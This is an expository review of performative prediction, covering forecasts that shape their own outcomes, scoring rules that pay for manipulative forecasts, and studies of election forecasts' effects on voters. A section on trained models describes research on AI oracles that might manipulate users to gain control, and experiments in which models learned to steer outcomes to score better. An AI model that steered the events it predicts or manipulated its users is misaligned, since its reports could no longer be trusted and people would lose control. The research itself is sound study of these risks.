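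The bank may also be unable to estimate such a formula from past records. Suppose it has always calculated its predictions from income and savings using the same smooth function. Applicants with the same income and savings then received the same prediction, so the bank can't use the records to separate the effect of being poor from the effect of being charged a high rate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe work showing that the bank could separate the two if it had varied its predictions at random and kept a record of them.

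Neural networks raise a further difficulty because their loss is not convex in their parameters. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) assume that people respond to a model's predictions rather than to its parameters, so two networks with different parameters but the same predictions produce the same data. This lets them prove convergence under weaker conditions on the parameters. The original conditions are still in common use. For example, *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (October 2026) restates them as the starting point for its analysis.

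### Assumptions that fail outside simulations

Most of these results assume that new data are easy to collect. In a simulation, a researcher can deploy a thousand models in an afternoon, but a bank would have to lend money under each model and wait to see who repaid, which can take years. Even in the easy case, convergence takes a few rounds, so an election forecaster who corrected the forecast once per general election would need decades to reach it.

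The basic framework also assumes that people finish reacting to one model before the next is deployed. Kehrenberg and colleagues contrast drivers, whose traffic may settle within hours of a new recommendation, with loan applicants, who learn gradually what a new model rewards. While people are still adjusting, a model that is optimal for the final data may perform badly. Some researchers have extended the framework so that today's data depend on yesterday's as well as on the current model, but the bank then has to learn both how fast people adapt and how they behave once they have adapted.

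In the standard formulation, people react to the exact parameters of the model. Most applicants never see the parameters and know only the decisions that they and their acquaintances received. Many simulations go further and assume that every applicant adjusts perfectly to the bank's formula. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that if some applicants do not adjust at all, there may be no stable model.

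The framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. This is doubtful for public forecasts, because an audience that has been misled several times may stop paying attention and so respond differently to the same model.

Researchers could test these assumptions if they had a record of how a real population responded to a range of models. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has collected one. Collecting it would be expensive and sometimes unethical, and the record would cover only the models that someone had deployed. Experiments on performative prediction therefore use either invented data or, like the credit simulation, real records with an invented reaction added.

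### Calibrated forecasts for any audience

Retraining also requires people to react gradually, but institutions often act at a threshold. In some schools, counsellors give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed level. As in the example of the government and the outbreak, a threshold can leave a forecaster with no correct forecast to publish. Perdomo proved in 2025 that a forecaster can still learn to make calibrated forecasts, however people respond, provided that the outcomes lie between known limits, the forecaster observes many of them, and the published forecast is partly random.

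His definition of calibration uses a list of tests. Let x be a person's characteristics, p the forecast published for that person, and y the outcome. Each test is a function c that assigns a weight to every combination of x and p, and the forecasts pass if

the average of c(x, p) × (y − p) is close to zero.

If c is always 1, passing means the forecasts are right on average. If c is 1 for girls and 0 for boys, passing means they are right on average for girls. The weight c can also depend on the forecast, for example by counting errors on high forecasts more heavily.

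Perdomo's method comes from an older problem, a game between a forecaster and an opponent. In each round the forecaster states a probability, and the opponent sees it and then chooses the outcome, perhaps purely to prove the forecaster wrong. Statisticians and computer scientists have known since the 1990s that the forecaster can still stay calibrated over many rounds. Perdomo's main step was to treat the public as the opponent. People who react to a forecast, even abruptly, can do no more damage than an opponent who is free to choose any outcome, so the forecaster doesn't need to assume that the response function is continuous.

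One of the algorithms he uses, called K29, shows how this is possible. Before each forecast, it adds up the past errors y − p, giving more weight to errors on similar people who received similar forecasts. The total, S(p), depends on the forecast p that it is considering. If S(p) is positive, forecasts like p have been too low, and if it is negative, they have been too high. The algorithm then follows three rules:

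- If S(1) is zero or positive, it publishes 100%.
- If S(0) is zero or negative, it publishes 0%.
- Otherwise S is positive at 0 and negative at 1, and it publishes a forecast at which S is zero.

Such a forecast exists by the intermediate value theorem, because the weights change smoothly with p and so S has no jumps. Simon used the same theorem, but he had to assume that the voters' behaviour was continuous, whereas here the forecaster guarantees continuity by choosing the weights.

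Whether the chosen forecast turns out too high or too low, its error can't reinforce the accumulated error from earlier rounds, so the square of the accumulated error grows by at most a fixed amount each round. After n rounds, the accumulated error is therefore at most proportional to √n, and the average error is at most proportional to 1/√n.

The last step turns this record into a method for making new forecasts. The forecaster keeps the rule used in each of the n rounds, and for each new person picks one of those rules at random and publishes its forecast. Perdomo shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error on every test is then at most

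Regret(n)/n + 4√((log m + log(1/δ))/n)

where m is the number of tests and Regret(n) is the algorithm's limit on the accumulated error. Collecting a hundred times as much data cuts the bound to a tenth. With a single test and 95% confidence, it comes to about 8 percentage points after 10,000 outcomes and 0.8 points after a million. A state school system might have enough students for this, but no country will ever hold 10,000 general elections.

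The outbreak example shows why the forecasts have to be random. Suppose the same situation arises many times, and each time the forecaster tosses a coin and publishes either 50% or 50.1%. Only the second number is high enough to make the government act, so an outbreak always follows the first forecast and never follows the second. The forecasts average 50.05%, and outbreaks occur half the time. Any test whose weights change smoothly gives almost the same weight to 50% and 50.1%, so the errors nearly cancel and the forecasts pass.

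This doesn't help a reader who sees the published number and knows the exact threshold. That reader knows that an outbreak is certain after a forecast of 50% and won't happen after one of 50.1%, so each forecast is wrong by about 50 percentage points. A test that gave weight only to forecasts above 50% would expose these errors, but its weight jumps at the threshold. K29 guarantees forecasts that are right on average only under tests whose weight varies continuously with the forecast.

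Perdomo also assumes that a forecast about a person can affect only that person's outcome, not their characteristics or other people's outcomes. This assumption fits a student whose past grades are already on record, but not loan applicants who rearrange their finances, or drivers, whose journey times depend on the forecasts other drivers receive.

### Perfect calibration with the worst possible accuracy

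For events that either happen or do not, Perdomo shows that forecasts that pass a suitable set of these tests are also performatively stable, but they may still be the worst forecasts available. In his example, the true probability of an event is one percentage point higher than the published forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point lower if the forecast is above 50%.

No single forecast is exactly right here. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a number just above it passes every test whose weights change smoothly. But the event then happens about half the time, and the average squared loss is about 0.25, which is as bad as any forecast can do. If the forecaster had always published 0%, the event would have happened 1% of the time and the average loss would have been 0.01. Always publishing 100% would have given the same loss.

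Calibration tests can't detect whether a forecast changed the outcome, because they compare forecasts only with the outcomes that followed. If publishing a forecast of 50% makes an event happen half the time, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated but has also made the event as unpredictable as possible.

Low performative risk is also a poor goal if it is the only one. Suppose the forecast is of whether a student will drop out of school. A forecast of 0% that leads almost every student to stay is as accurate as a forecast of 100% that leads almost every student to leave. Perdomo notes that a forecaster who cares which of these happens can choose a loss that depends on the outcome itself as well as the error.

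### Learning a pattern and steering a population

Anyone who deploys a model can lower its performative risk in two ways. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a possible replacement. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk of θ into two parts:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first part is the new model's loss on the current data. Reducing it is learning, the usual aim of machine learning. The part in brackets is the change in loss that comes from changing the data. A forecaster who reduces this part is steering, which means choosing a forecast for its effect on the outcome.

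In the first lending example, the bank's stable forecast was 20% and its optimal forecast was 10%. If the bank switched to 10% and borrowers did not react, its loss would rise from 0.16 to 0.17 because the forecast would be less accurate. Borrowers do react to the lower interest rate, which reduces the loss by 0.016 to 0.154, so the improvement over the stable forecast comes entirely from steering.

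How much a company can gain this way depends on how far its predictions move people. A navigation service that most drivers use can redirect a city's traffic, whereas one with few users has to take traffic as it finds it. Hardt and his co-authors turned this into a measure in *Performative Power* (2022). They take a set of actions open to a company, such as changes to its algorithm, and calculate how much each action would change the behaviour of the average user. Performative power is the largest of these average changes:

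P = the maximum, over all actions, of the average distance between what users do now and what they would do after the action

A company can gain from steering by at most a constant times its performative power, P. A company with no performative power can only learn, much as a small firm in a competitive market has to accept the going price.

In a simple economic model, the same researchers found that a monopoly has the most performative power, and that the ability to personalise predictions increases it. Two companies offering identical services have none, because users who dislike what one company does can freely switch to the other. Real services are rarely identical, so this last result is an extreme case.

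Trying every possible action would be impractical, but the effect of any one of them gives a lower limit for P. *Performative Power* takes such an estimate from a 2015 study of search advertising. Moving an advertisement from the second position to the first raised clicks per showing by 0.0048, a 21% increase over the second position's average of about 0.0233.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured the effect directly in a randomised experiment. They built a browser extension that rearranged the search results its users saw, choosing the arrangement at random, and recorded tens of thousands of clicks. Search engines usually put the most relevant result first, so without random assignment, a count of clicks would mix the effect of a result's position with that of its quality. Consistently moving the top result down the page reduced its clicks by as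 much as 66%.

The experiment was designed with a European antitrust case in mind, in which the European Commission accused Google of placing its own shopping comparison service above those of its competitors. To estimate Google's power over a competing site, the researchers combined their measurement with some assumptions. Suppose 80% of the site's visits from search engines come through Google, and 70% of those occur while the site is in one of the top two positions. Suppose also that the effect is a fifth smaller than the one measured for the top position. Google could then influence

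0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 30%

of the site's search traffic. Only the 66% comes from the experiment. The Commission's own decision gives some support for the first assumption, since it reported that Google accounted for up to 82% of traffic to comparison shopping services in 2012.

These are measurements of real people, which the retraining literature lacks, and they show that a widely used ranking can change behaviour substantially. But ranking works partly by saving effort, because the top result is the easiest to click. A published vote forecast doesn't save people effort in this way and has to change what they believe or how they choose to act, so its effect could be far smaller than 66%.

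## Why rewarding accuracy can reward manipulation

When a forecast affects the event, a proper scoring rule can pay more for a false forecast than for the correct one.

Suppose an analyst publishes the chance that a small airline will go bankrupt this year. The airline's suppliers read the forecast, and the higher it is, the fewer of them will sell to the airline on credit. As a result,

chance of bankruptcy = 0.2 + 0.4 × forecast

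The only correct forecast is 1/3, since 0.2 + 0.4 × 1/3 = 1/3. The analyst's employer pays her $1,000 × (1 − Brier score). If she publishes 1/3, her expected Brier score is 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.222, and she can expect $778. If she publishes 0%, suppliers relax and the chance of bankruptcy falls to 20%. Her score is then 1 if the airline fails and 0 if it survives, so her expected score is 0.200 and she can expect $800. She therefore earns more by telling readers there is no risk, when the risk is 20%, than by publishing the correct forecast.

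The analyst controls both parts of the expected Brier score, the squared error and the uncertainty of the event, whereas a rain forecaster controls only the squared error.

| Forecast | Chance of bankruptcy | Squared error | Uncertainty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| 20% | 28% | 0.006 | 0.202 | 0.208 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.010 | 0.240 | 0.250 |

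She has an incentive to match the outcome, which favors a forecast of 33.3%, and an incentive to make the outcome easier to predict, which favors a forecast closer to 0%. Near the correct forecast, the second incentive is always stronger. Because the error is squared, a small lie barely increases it, while the uncertainty falls roughly in proportion to the lie. Lowering the forecast from 33.3% to 32.3% adds 0.00004 to the squared error and takes 0.00135 off the uncertainty.

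This lie happens to help the airline. If the chance of bankruptcy were instead 0.4 + 0.4 × forecast, the correct forecast would be 2/3, but the analyst would do best by publishing 100%. Doing so would raise the chance of bankruptcy to 80% and improve her expected score from 0.222 to 0.200, the same gain as before.

### Drift, reversion and audits

The direction of the profitable lie depends on how the audience reacts. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, compares two reactions. In the drift model, the true chance moves part of the way from some starting value toward the forecast:

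new chance = α × forecast + (1 − α) × starting chance

The first airline fits this model with α = 0.4 and a starting chance of 1/3. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a false report always has a worse expected score when it doesn't affect the event. Chan proves that under any such rule, the forecaster can gain by reporting something other than the starting chance, unless that chance is 0%, 50% or 100%. In his calculations with three common rules, forecasters understate chances below 50% and overstate those above it.

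In the reversion model, confident forecasts push the chance toward 50%. For example, supporters of a candidate who looks certain to win may stay at home. The new chance is a weighted average of 50% and the starting chance, and the weight on 50% is 4 × (forecast − 0.5)². The forecaster scores better by sounding less certain. If the starting chance is 20%, the correct public forecast is about 27%, because publishing it makes the true chance about 27%. But publishing about 32% gets the best Brier score, because it keeps the true chance down at 24%.

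Chan counts a forecast as honest only if it equals the starting chance. This is reasonable under drift, where the starting chance is also the fixed point. It is odd under reversion, where publishing a forecast of 20% would produce a true chance of about 31%. A more natural test is whether the forecast equals the fixed point, but the best-scoring forecast in the example above fails that test too.

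Chan's remedy is an audit. Suppose the chance that an auditor catches the airline analyst is the squared difference between her forecast and 1/3. If the fine equals the most that a Brier score could cost her, $1,000, her best forecast rises from 0% to 27.8%. A fine ten times as large raises it to 32.7%. No finite fine brings it to 1/3 while her pay depends on accuracy. If she earned a flat salary instead, her best forecast would be 1/3, because she would care only about avoiding the fine. But the auditor needs a good estimate of the true chance, and an employer who had one would have less need of an analyst. He also says it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

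### How far the best-scoring forecast can stray

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids the problem for all audiences. For every such rule, and every forecast that gives each outcome some chance, there is an audience for which that forecast is the only correct one but a false forecast scores better. This holds even for audiences that dampen the forecast's influence, with slopes below 1. The problem is also common. If the response function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is also correct is zero, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome no chance.

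For the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, the reason takes one line. Let b be the slope of the response function R at the forecast p. At the lowest point of the expected score its slope is zero, which gives

p − R(p) = b × (p − 0.5)

The left side is the forecast's error. It is zero only if the forecast has no effect at that point (b = 0) or happens to be 50%, and either would be a coincidence.

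By the same equation, the error can be at most the slope times the distance of the forecast from 50%, and therefore at most half the slope. The airline analyst's error reaches this limit, since 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and her forecast of 0% is 20 points too low. If changing the forecast by one percentage point changed the chance by only a tenth of a point, the best-scoring forecast would be wrong by at most 5 points. So the temptation hardly matters unless the forecaster is influential.

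The distance from the best-scoring forecast to the correct one can be larger. With the Brier score, it is at most b/(1 − b) times the best-scoring forecast's distance from 50%, where b is now the steepest slope anywhere and must be below 1. For the airline, this limit is 33.3 points, which again equals the actual gap. The limit grows without bound as b approaches 1.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts of events with five possible outcomes, using 1,000 randomly generated linear response functions. They got a result within the time limit for 948 of them. The best-scoring forecast differed from the true probabilities by 0.10 on average, which is about the error of a forecast that puts one outcome 7 percentage points too high and another 7 points too low. Because the audiences were invented, these figures show how strong the incentive can be, but not how strong it usually is.

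### What a better scoring rule can repair

A scoring rule can be designed to keep the error small when there are only two outcomes. Every proper rule corresponds to a convex curve G, whose height G(q) is the expected reward of an honest forecaster when the true chance is q. The equation above then becomes

p − R(p) = b × G′(p)/G″(p)

where G′ is the slope of the curve and G″ its curvature. The slope is what a forecaster gains by making the event more likely, and the curvature is the penalty for misstating its chance. The error is small if the penalty is large compared with the gain. An exponential curve, G(q) = e^(Kq), keeps the ratio at 1/K everywhere, so a large enough K makes the error as small as anyone likes.

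The drawback is that the stakes become very uneven. To keep the airline analyst within one percentage point of the truth, K must be 40. The rule then penalizes the same small misstatement nearly 800 times as heavily when the chance is near 67% as when it is near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that any rule achieving this kind of accuracy has stakes that vary exponentially. An employer would have to offer a human expert millions of dollars for precision at one probability and a few cents at another, and an AI model trained on such a rule might learn very little about the probabilities where the stakes are low.

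With three outcomes, even this repair is impossible. Some error remains under any rule, and when the audience reacts weakly, that error is at least proportional to the strength of the reaction. Roughly, this is because a forecast of a three-way election can be wrong in more ways than a rule can strongly penalize. A rule may heavily penalize misstating candidate A's chances, but the forecaster can instead shift a little probability from B to C for a small penalty. If this changes how people vote for A, the forecaster may gain a lot.

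Even a forecaster who never publishes anything false may prefer one outcome to another. Suppose a bank's depositors would react so that a published forecast of either 10% or 95% for a bank run would be correct. The expected Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.0475, and lower is better, so a forecaster rewarded for accuracy has an incentive to publish the 95% forecast, which makes a run likely.

### An impossibility theorem

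Boeken and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, one for each response that people might choose. These forecasts do not remove the incentive to lie, because the forecaster can still influence which response people choose.

In an example adapted from the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, a publisher asks an analyst how likely a book is to become a bestseller with each of two covers, then picks the cover with the higher figure. The true chances are 50% with cover A and 25% with cover B. If the analyst reports both honestly, the publisher picks A, and the analyst's expected Brier score is 0.25 (lower is better). If she reports 20% for A and 25% for B, the publisher picks B, and her expected score improves to 0.1875. Nobody finds out that the figure for A was false, because that cover is never used. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that with a single forecaster,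 no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that the decision maker chooses the option they would most prefer.

In that example, the forecast that someone checks is at least true, but Boeken and colleagues proved that in general it can be false. Their argument needs one option whose result is hard to predict and one whose result is easy. Suppose an event has a 50% chance under the hard option and a 10% chance under the easy one, so that correct forecasts have expected scores of 0.25 and 0.09, where lower is better. Suppose also that people choose the hard option whenever the published forecasts are close to correct, and the easy option otherwise. A forecaster who says 20% for the easy option has an expected score of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. This is slightly worse than the 0.09 for a correct forecast of the same option, but far better than the 0.25 the forecaster would get by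 publishing correct forecasts, which lead people to choose the hard option. The argument applies to any rule that sometimes gives a wrong forecast of an easy event a better score than a correct forecast of a hard one. All ordinary scoring rules do this except the useless one that gives the same score whatever happens.

The theorem concerns rules that must work for every possible audience, and few real audiences would behave so perversely. An employer who knows more about the audience can do better. If the publisher always picks the cover with the better forecast, paying the analyst $1,000 for a bestseller removes her reason to talk down cover A, since she earns $500 on average by being honest and $250 by talking it down. The publisher can add a small bonus for accuracy, as long as it is worth less than that difference. This works when the decision maker can put a value on success. A government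 responding to an epidemic would first have to agree on the value of everything its response affects.

### Scoring only what nobody read

Another way to remove the incentive is to reward forecasters only for forecasts that could not have influenced anyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke's *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) proposed this for AI systems that only answer questions, out of concern that a sufficiently capable system might choose answers that manipulated its users into giving it more control.

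In one design, a random device occasionally hides the system's answer from everyone. An automatic process stores the hidden answer and, once the outcome is known, rewards the system using a proper scoring rule. Otherwise, people read the answer and the system gets zero reward, whatever happens. Since an unread answer has no effect on the outcome, the scoring rule is proper again, and the system does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

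The drawback is that the forecasts people read are predictions of what would happen if no one read them. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment, a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a forecast was published, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would otherwise have made 6, the network learned to predict 6, and publishing this raised the profit to 7.8. A published forecast of 10.5 would have come true. During training, the error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

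Sometimes people want to know what would happen if nobody read the forecast. A warning about a danger is useful because people can act on it and prove it wrong. Under Chan's drift model, the difficulty disappears because the starting chance is also the correct public forecast.

The method also requires many questions. If the device hides one answer in a hundred, collecting 1,000 scored answers takes about 100,000 questions. People must also be willing to go without the hidden answers. If they ask a second system the same question whenever an answer is hidden, the first system may predict what happens after people read the second system's answer. And an answer about whether a medical treatment works can be scored only if doctors try the treatment when that answer is hidden. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers go unread only inside the model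 of the world that the system uses for planning. This avoids withholding real answers, but the quality of the forecasts is limited by the quality of that model.

### Scoring the error without the uncertainty

The airline analyst lied because her score included the uncertainty of the event. Boeken and colleagues propose estimating the squared error separately from that uncertainty and basing her pay on the estimate. This takes two outcomes that follow the same forecast, because a single bankruptcy after a forecast of 33% could mean a bad forecast or bad luck.

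Suppose the analyst publishes one figure, f, for two similar airlines, and each then fails with the same chance q, independently of the other. For this case their formula gives her a penalty of

- (1 − f)² if both fail,
- f² if neither fails,
- −f(1 − f), which is a bonus, if exactly one fails.

The average penalty is (q − f)². Two airlines in the same position are most likely to fare differently when their fate is hard to predict, so the bonus offsets the penalty the analyst would get just because events are unpredictable, and she has no reason to avoid such events. If she publishes 0%, her penalty is 1 when both airlines fail, which happens 4% of the time, so her average penalty is 0.04. If she publishes 1/3, her average penalty is zero.

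This estimates the divergence between the forecast and the outcomes it produced. You can compute it without knowing the response function, and larger groups of outcomes make it less noisy without changing its average. But the method needs repeated outcomes under the same forecast, which a bank can get by issuing the same credit score to thousands of people but which a presidential election can't provide. The method also assumes that a correct forecast exists. If there are several, it scores them all the same, so the forecaster in the bank run example would no longer earn extra by announcing the run, but wouldn't earn extra by preventing it either.

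### Making forecasters compete

If two forecasters predict the same event, its uncertainty affects both scores equally, so subtracting one score from the other removes it. Suppose the airline analyst has a rival, suppliers react to the average of their two forecasts, and each is paid according to how far her Brier score beats the other's. If both publish 1/3, they tie. If the analyst publishes 0% instead, the average falls to 16.7% and the chance of bankruptcy to 26.7%. This makes the event easier to predict, but by the same amount for both. The squared distance from that chance is 0.071 for her forecast and 0.004 for her rival's, so she loses.

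Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, proved a similar result for decisions such as choosing a book cover. Two or more forecasters each give a forecast for every option, and the decision maker judges each option by its most favourable forecast. Each forecaster is paid her own score minus the average score of the others. In equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing only her own report, the decision maker picks the best option and every forecaster reports truthfully on that option.

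The proof covers the two ways of misleading the publisher, and in both the liar loses money to the other analyst. If one analyst claims that cover B has a 60% chance, the publisher will choose B whatever the other says, so the other can report the true 25% and win. If one analyst claims that cover A has only a 20% chance, the other can report the true 50%. The publisher then chooses A, and the first analyst pays for an error of 30 points.

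Hudson also proved that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule can achieve this, so an organisation is unlikely to create honest incentives by accident. Forecasters still have only a weak reason to be honest about options that nobody chooses, though the decision maker can strengthen it by sometimes choosing at random among acceptable options. A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Real forecasters have different information, and Hudson leaves that case to future work.

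### What trained models have done

The theorems above describe which forecasts would be rewarded if a forecaster understood the audience and chose the forecast with the best expected score. They don't show that a forecasting system would behave this way, but one could do so without intending to influence anyone. Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* describes a fictional machine built to predict everything from the weather to politics. Its makers want only accuracy, but its answers shape events. A cluster of connections inside the machine survives because it supplies useful information, and its position also allows it to serve other ends. Nobody chose this outcome, because the training process kept whatever improved the predictions.

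Gradient descent, the most common way of training a neural network, doesn't reward steering directly. It makes small corrections that would have reduced the error on outcomes already recorded and, like repeated retraining, treats those outcomes as fixed. Hudson lists ways steering could still arise. For example, a model might search possible answers for the one with the best expected score, or developers might repeatedly keep the models that perform best. A model trained only on historical data might also behave differently once it can affect what it predicts.

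Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested the effect of selecting among models. In their simplest experiment, a model predicted two random numbers, each averaging zero, so the most accurate prediction was always zero for both. But if the model predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other varied less at the next step and became easier to predict. Models trained by gradient descent alone did not learn to do this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many models side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many models now predicted more than 0.5, which made their current predictions less accurate but the next ones easier. Each model was still trained by gradient descent, and the change came from selecting models whose earlier predictions had made their later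 task easier.

The same researchers simulated a service that recommends content and is judged on how well it predicts clicks. Population-based training made the simulated users' interests shift earlier and further. The researchers also moved the models between separate copies of the environment, so that no model stayed long enough to benefit from its own influence. This stopped the behaviour in the simple tests but did not work well in the recommendation experiment.

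Hudson deliberately produced steering in experiments. A model predicted the results of eight possible actions, and a simulated decision maker used the predictions to choose among them. Unlike ordinary training, the training took account of how each prediction changed the choice. Without a competing set of predictions, the model became very accurate about the actions the decision maker chose. Its accuracy over all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. When training instead rewarded the model for beating a second set of predictions, accuracy over all eight actions kept rising and the decisions kept improving.

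A second experiment began with models that had already learned to steer outcomes. Competition between two slightly different predictions from the same model reduced the steering more, and faster, than further training in which predictions had no influence. This modestly supports joint scoring when forecasters disagree, the case that the theorem leaves open, but both predictions came from one network in an artificial world.

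There is little evidence from outside simulations. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* collects cases that resemble the problems in Demski's story. Several involve traders who tried to move a market or audiences who reacted to a forecast. Its only example of a prediction system that makes the world more predictable is the introduction of permanent surnames, which officials imposed deliberately and which helped states tax and conscript their subjects. The collection ends with a request for more examples, and none of its cases involves a trained model.

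## What election forecasts do to voters and campaigns

Elections provide far more evidence than trained models do about how real audiences respond to forecasts, because people have been publishing election forecasts, and worrying about their effects, for generations. The effect is still hard to measure because the news that changes a forecast also reaches voters directly.

### Separating a forecast from the news

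Suppose a candidate performs badly in a debate on Thursday. By Friday the published chance that she will win has fallen from 60% to 45%, and over the weekend her donations halve. Her donors may have reacted to the forecast or to the debate itself. Collecting more cases in which forecasts and donations fell together wouldn't show which, because bad debates lower both.

Comparing elections raises the same difficulty. Turnout tends to be higher in close races, as it would be if forecasts of an easy win kept people at home. But Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) point out in *One in a Million* that close races also attract more campaign spending, news coverage and party contact. Any of these could raise turnout even if no voter had seen a forecast.

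Researchers can isolate a forecast's effect by choosing at random who sees which forecast, or by finding occasions when a forecast moved for a reason unconnected with the race. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) describes one such occasion, on the night of the 2018 US congressional elections. At about 8:15 p.m., the live forecast on the site FiveThirtyEight gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives because its model mishandled some partial vote counts. On the betting market PredictIt, their chance then rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds briefly rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Traders seem to have followed the mistaken forecast, unless they were misreading the same partial counts themselves. The episode doesn't show whether voters respond in the same way.

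### Win probabilities and vote shares

Westwood and his co-authors were interested in a style of forecast that became prominent in the United States after 2008. Older reports gave a candidate's expected share of the vote. The newer ones combine many polls into a single chance of winning, which is usually a much more lopsided number. If v is the expected vote share in a two-candidate race and s is the standard error of that estimate, then

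chance of winning = Φ((v − 50)/s)

where Φ gives the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a given point. A candidate expected to get 52%, with a standard error of 2 points, has an 84% chance of winning. A newspaper could report the same estimate as 52% with a margin of error of 4 points, and many readers would take that for a tie.

The researchers' first experiment tested how people interpret the two formats. They showed 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center survey panel a projection for an imaginary Senate race, in which candidate A shared the respondent's views. They randomly assigned respondents to see A's expected vote share (between 45% and 55%), A's chance of winning (between 13% and 87%), or both. Those who saw only the chance of winning were 7 points more certain about who would win, on a 100-point scale.

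| Projection shown | Vote share respondents expected for A | Chance of winning they gave A |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the 87% figure expected a landslide. Some confused A's chance of winning with A's vote share, and 38% of all respondents gave the same number for both.

The data support the study's claim that probabilities make people more certain than vote shares do, but they do not show that the probability misled people more. Both groups underestimated A's chance of winning, by 17 points among those who saw the probability and 27 among those who saw the vote share. If turnout depends on how open people think the race is, the probability gave them the more accurate idea.

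The two formats were also not strictly equivalent. Half of the people who saw a vote share also saw a margin of error of 2 points, and a candidate at 55% with that margin would be almost certain to win. Anyone who took the margin literally should have been surer of the result than the people who saw an 87% chance of winning. But adding the margin had no detectable effect on respondents' judgments, so they seem to have ignored it.

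### A game in which voting costs a dollar

Around 93% of respondents in the survey said they would vote, whatever projection they saw. But people can say they will vote without spending anything, so the researchers designed a game in which voting cost money. They gave 1,171 people $15 each and assigned them to one of two teams for five rounds. In each round, players saw their team's vote share and chance of winning. They were told these numbers came from a poll of the players, but the researchers chose them at random. Players could then pay $1 to vote, which they were told would improve their team's chances. Each member of the winning team gained $2, and each member of the losing team lost $2.

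Players voted less as the stated chance of winning moved away from 50%. A chance of 70% lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points compared with even odds (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and a chance of 90% lowered it by 6.9 points (3.6 to 10.2). The vote share had no detectable effect, but its effect was estimated much less precisely, partly because the shares ranged only from 40% to 60%. Per percentage point, the estimate was about three-quarters as large as that for the probability. The researchers could show that a typical change in the probability mattered more than a typical change in the vote share, but not that vote shares have no effect.

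A more basic objection is that the game gives people a financial reason to abstain. Turning a loss into a win is worth $4 to a player, and voting costs $1, so a player who cares only about money should vote only if the chance of casting the deciding vote is above one in four. In a sizable group, the chance is much lower. A lopsided forecast therefore moved players toward abstaining, which made them more money.

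Political scientists often describe the decision to vote in a real election with a similar rule. A person votes if

P × B + D > C

where P is the chance of casting the deciding vote, B is the benefit if the preferred side wins, D is the satisfaction of doing one's duty, and C is the cost of voting. A forecast affects P. If B is a purely personal benefit, P × B is close to zero in any national election, and a forecast can hardly make it smaller. But some people vote for what they think is good for everyone. If a voter believes that the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of 300 million people, then even a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the result is worth $3,000. A forecast that cuts the chance to one in a billion reduces this to $30. Such a voter might reasonably stay at home.

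The players seem to have considered only whether the race was still open, not their chance of deciding the result. In a follow-up with 238 people, the researchers varied the stated size of the group from about 32 to about 512. This should have changed that chance a great deal, but they found no difference in how people responded to the forecast.

### From the game to an election result

Westwood and colleagues suggest that forecasts may have contributed to Hillary Clinton's defeat in 2016, when published estimates of her chance of winning ranged from 70% to 99%. Lower turnout alone could not have done this, because a forecast changes the result only if it keeps more of one side's supporters at home than the other's. In the game, players on the trailing side were discouraged about as much as players on the leading side. If that happens in an election, both candidates lose votes and the margin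 hardly changes.

The researchers argue that this happened, because more Democrats were following the forecasts. Every site they examined that published win probabilities had a left-leaning audience, and in a national survey an unusually high share of Democrats, more than 30%, expected one candidate to win comfortably.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. If a race would otherwise be tied, a forecast reaches 30% of one candidate's voters and 15% of the other's, and 5% of the voters it reaches stay home because of it, the first candidate loses 1.5% of her votes and the second loses 0.75%. The first candidate then loses the race by about 0.4 percentage points. Clinton lost Michigan by 0.2 points, Pennsylvania by 0.7 and Wisconsin by 0.8. An effect of this size could account for her loss in Michigan but not in the other two states, and she needed more than Michigan to win.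 If the forecast kept fewer voters at home or reached the two sides more equally, it might not account for any of the three losses. Nobody measured how many voters the forecasts reached or how many stayed home because of them.

### Tests in real elections

Gerber and colleagues ran two large field experiments on whether people are more likely to vote when they expect a close race. Before the 2010 elections for governor, they surveyed voters in 13 US states and showed each one a real poll. They randomly assigned some voters to see the poll with the narrowest gap between the candidates and others to see the one with the widest. They then checked official records to find out who had voted.

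Before seeing a poll, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that fewer than 100 votes would decide the race, which is far too high. The close poll raised this estimate by 2.5 percentage points. But people who had come to expect a close race were no more likely to vote.

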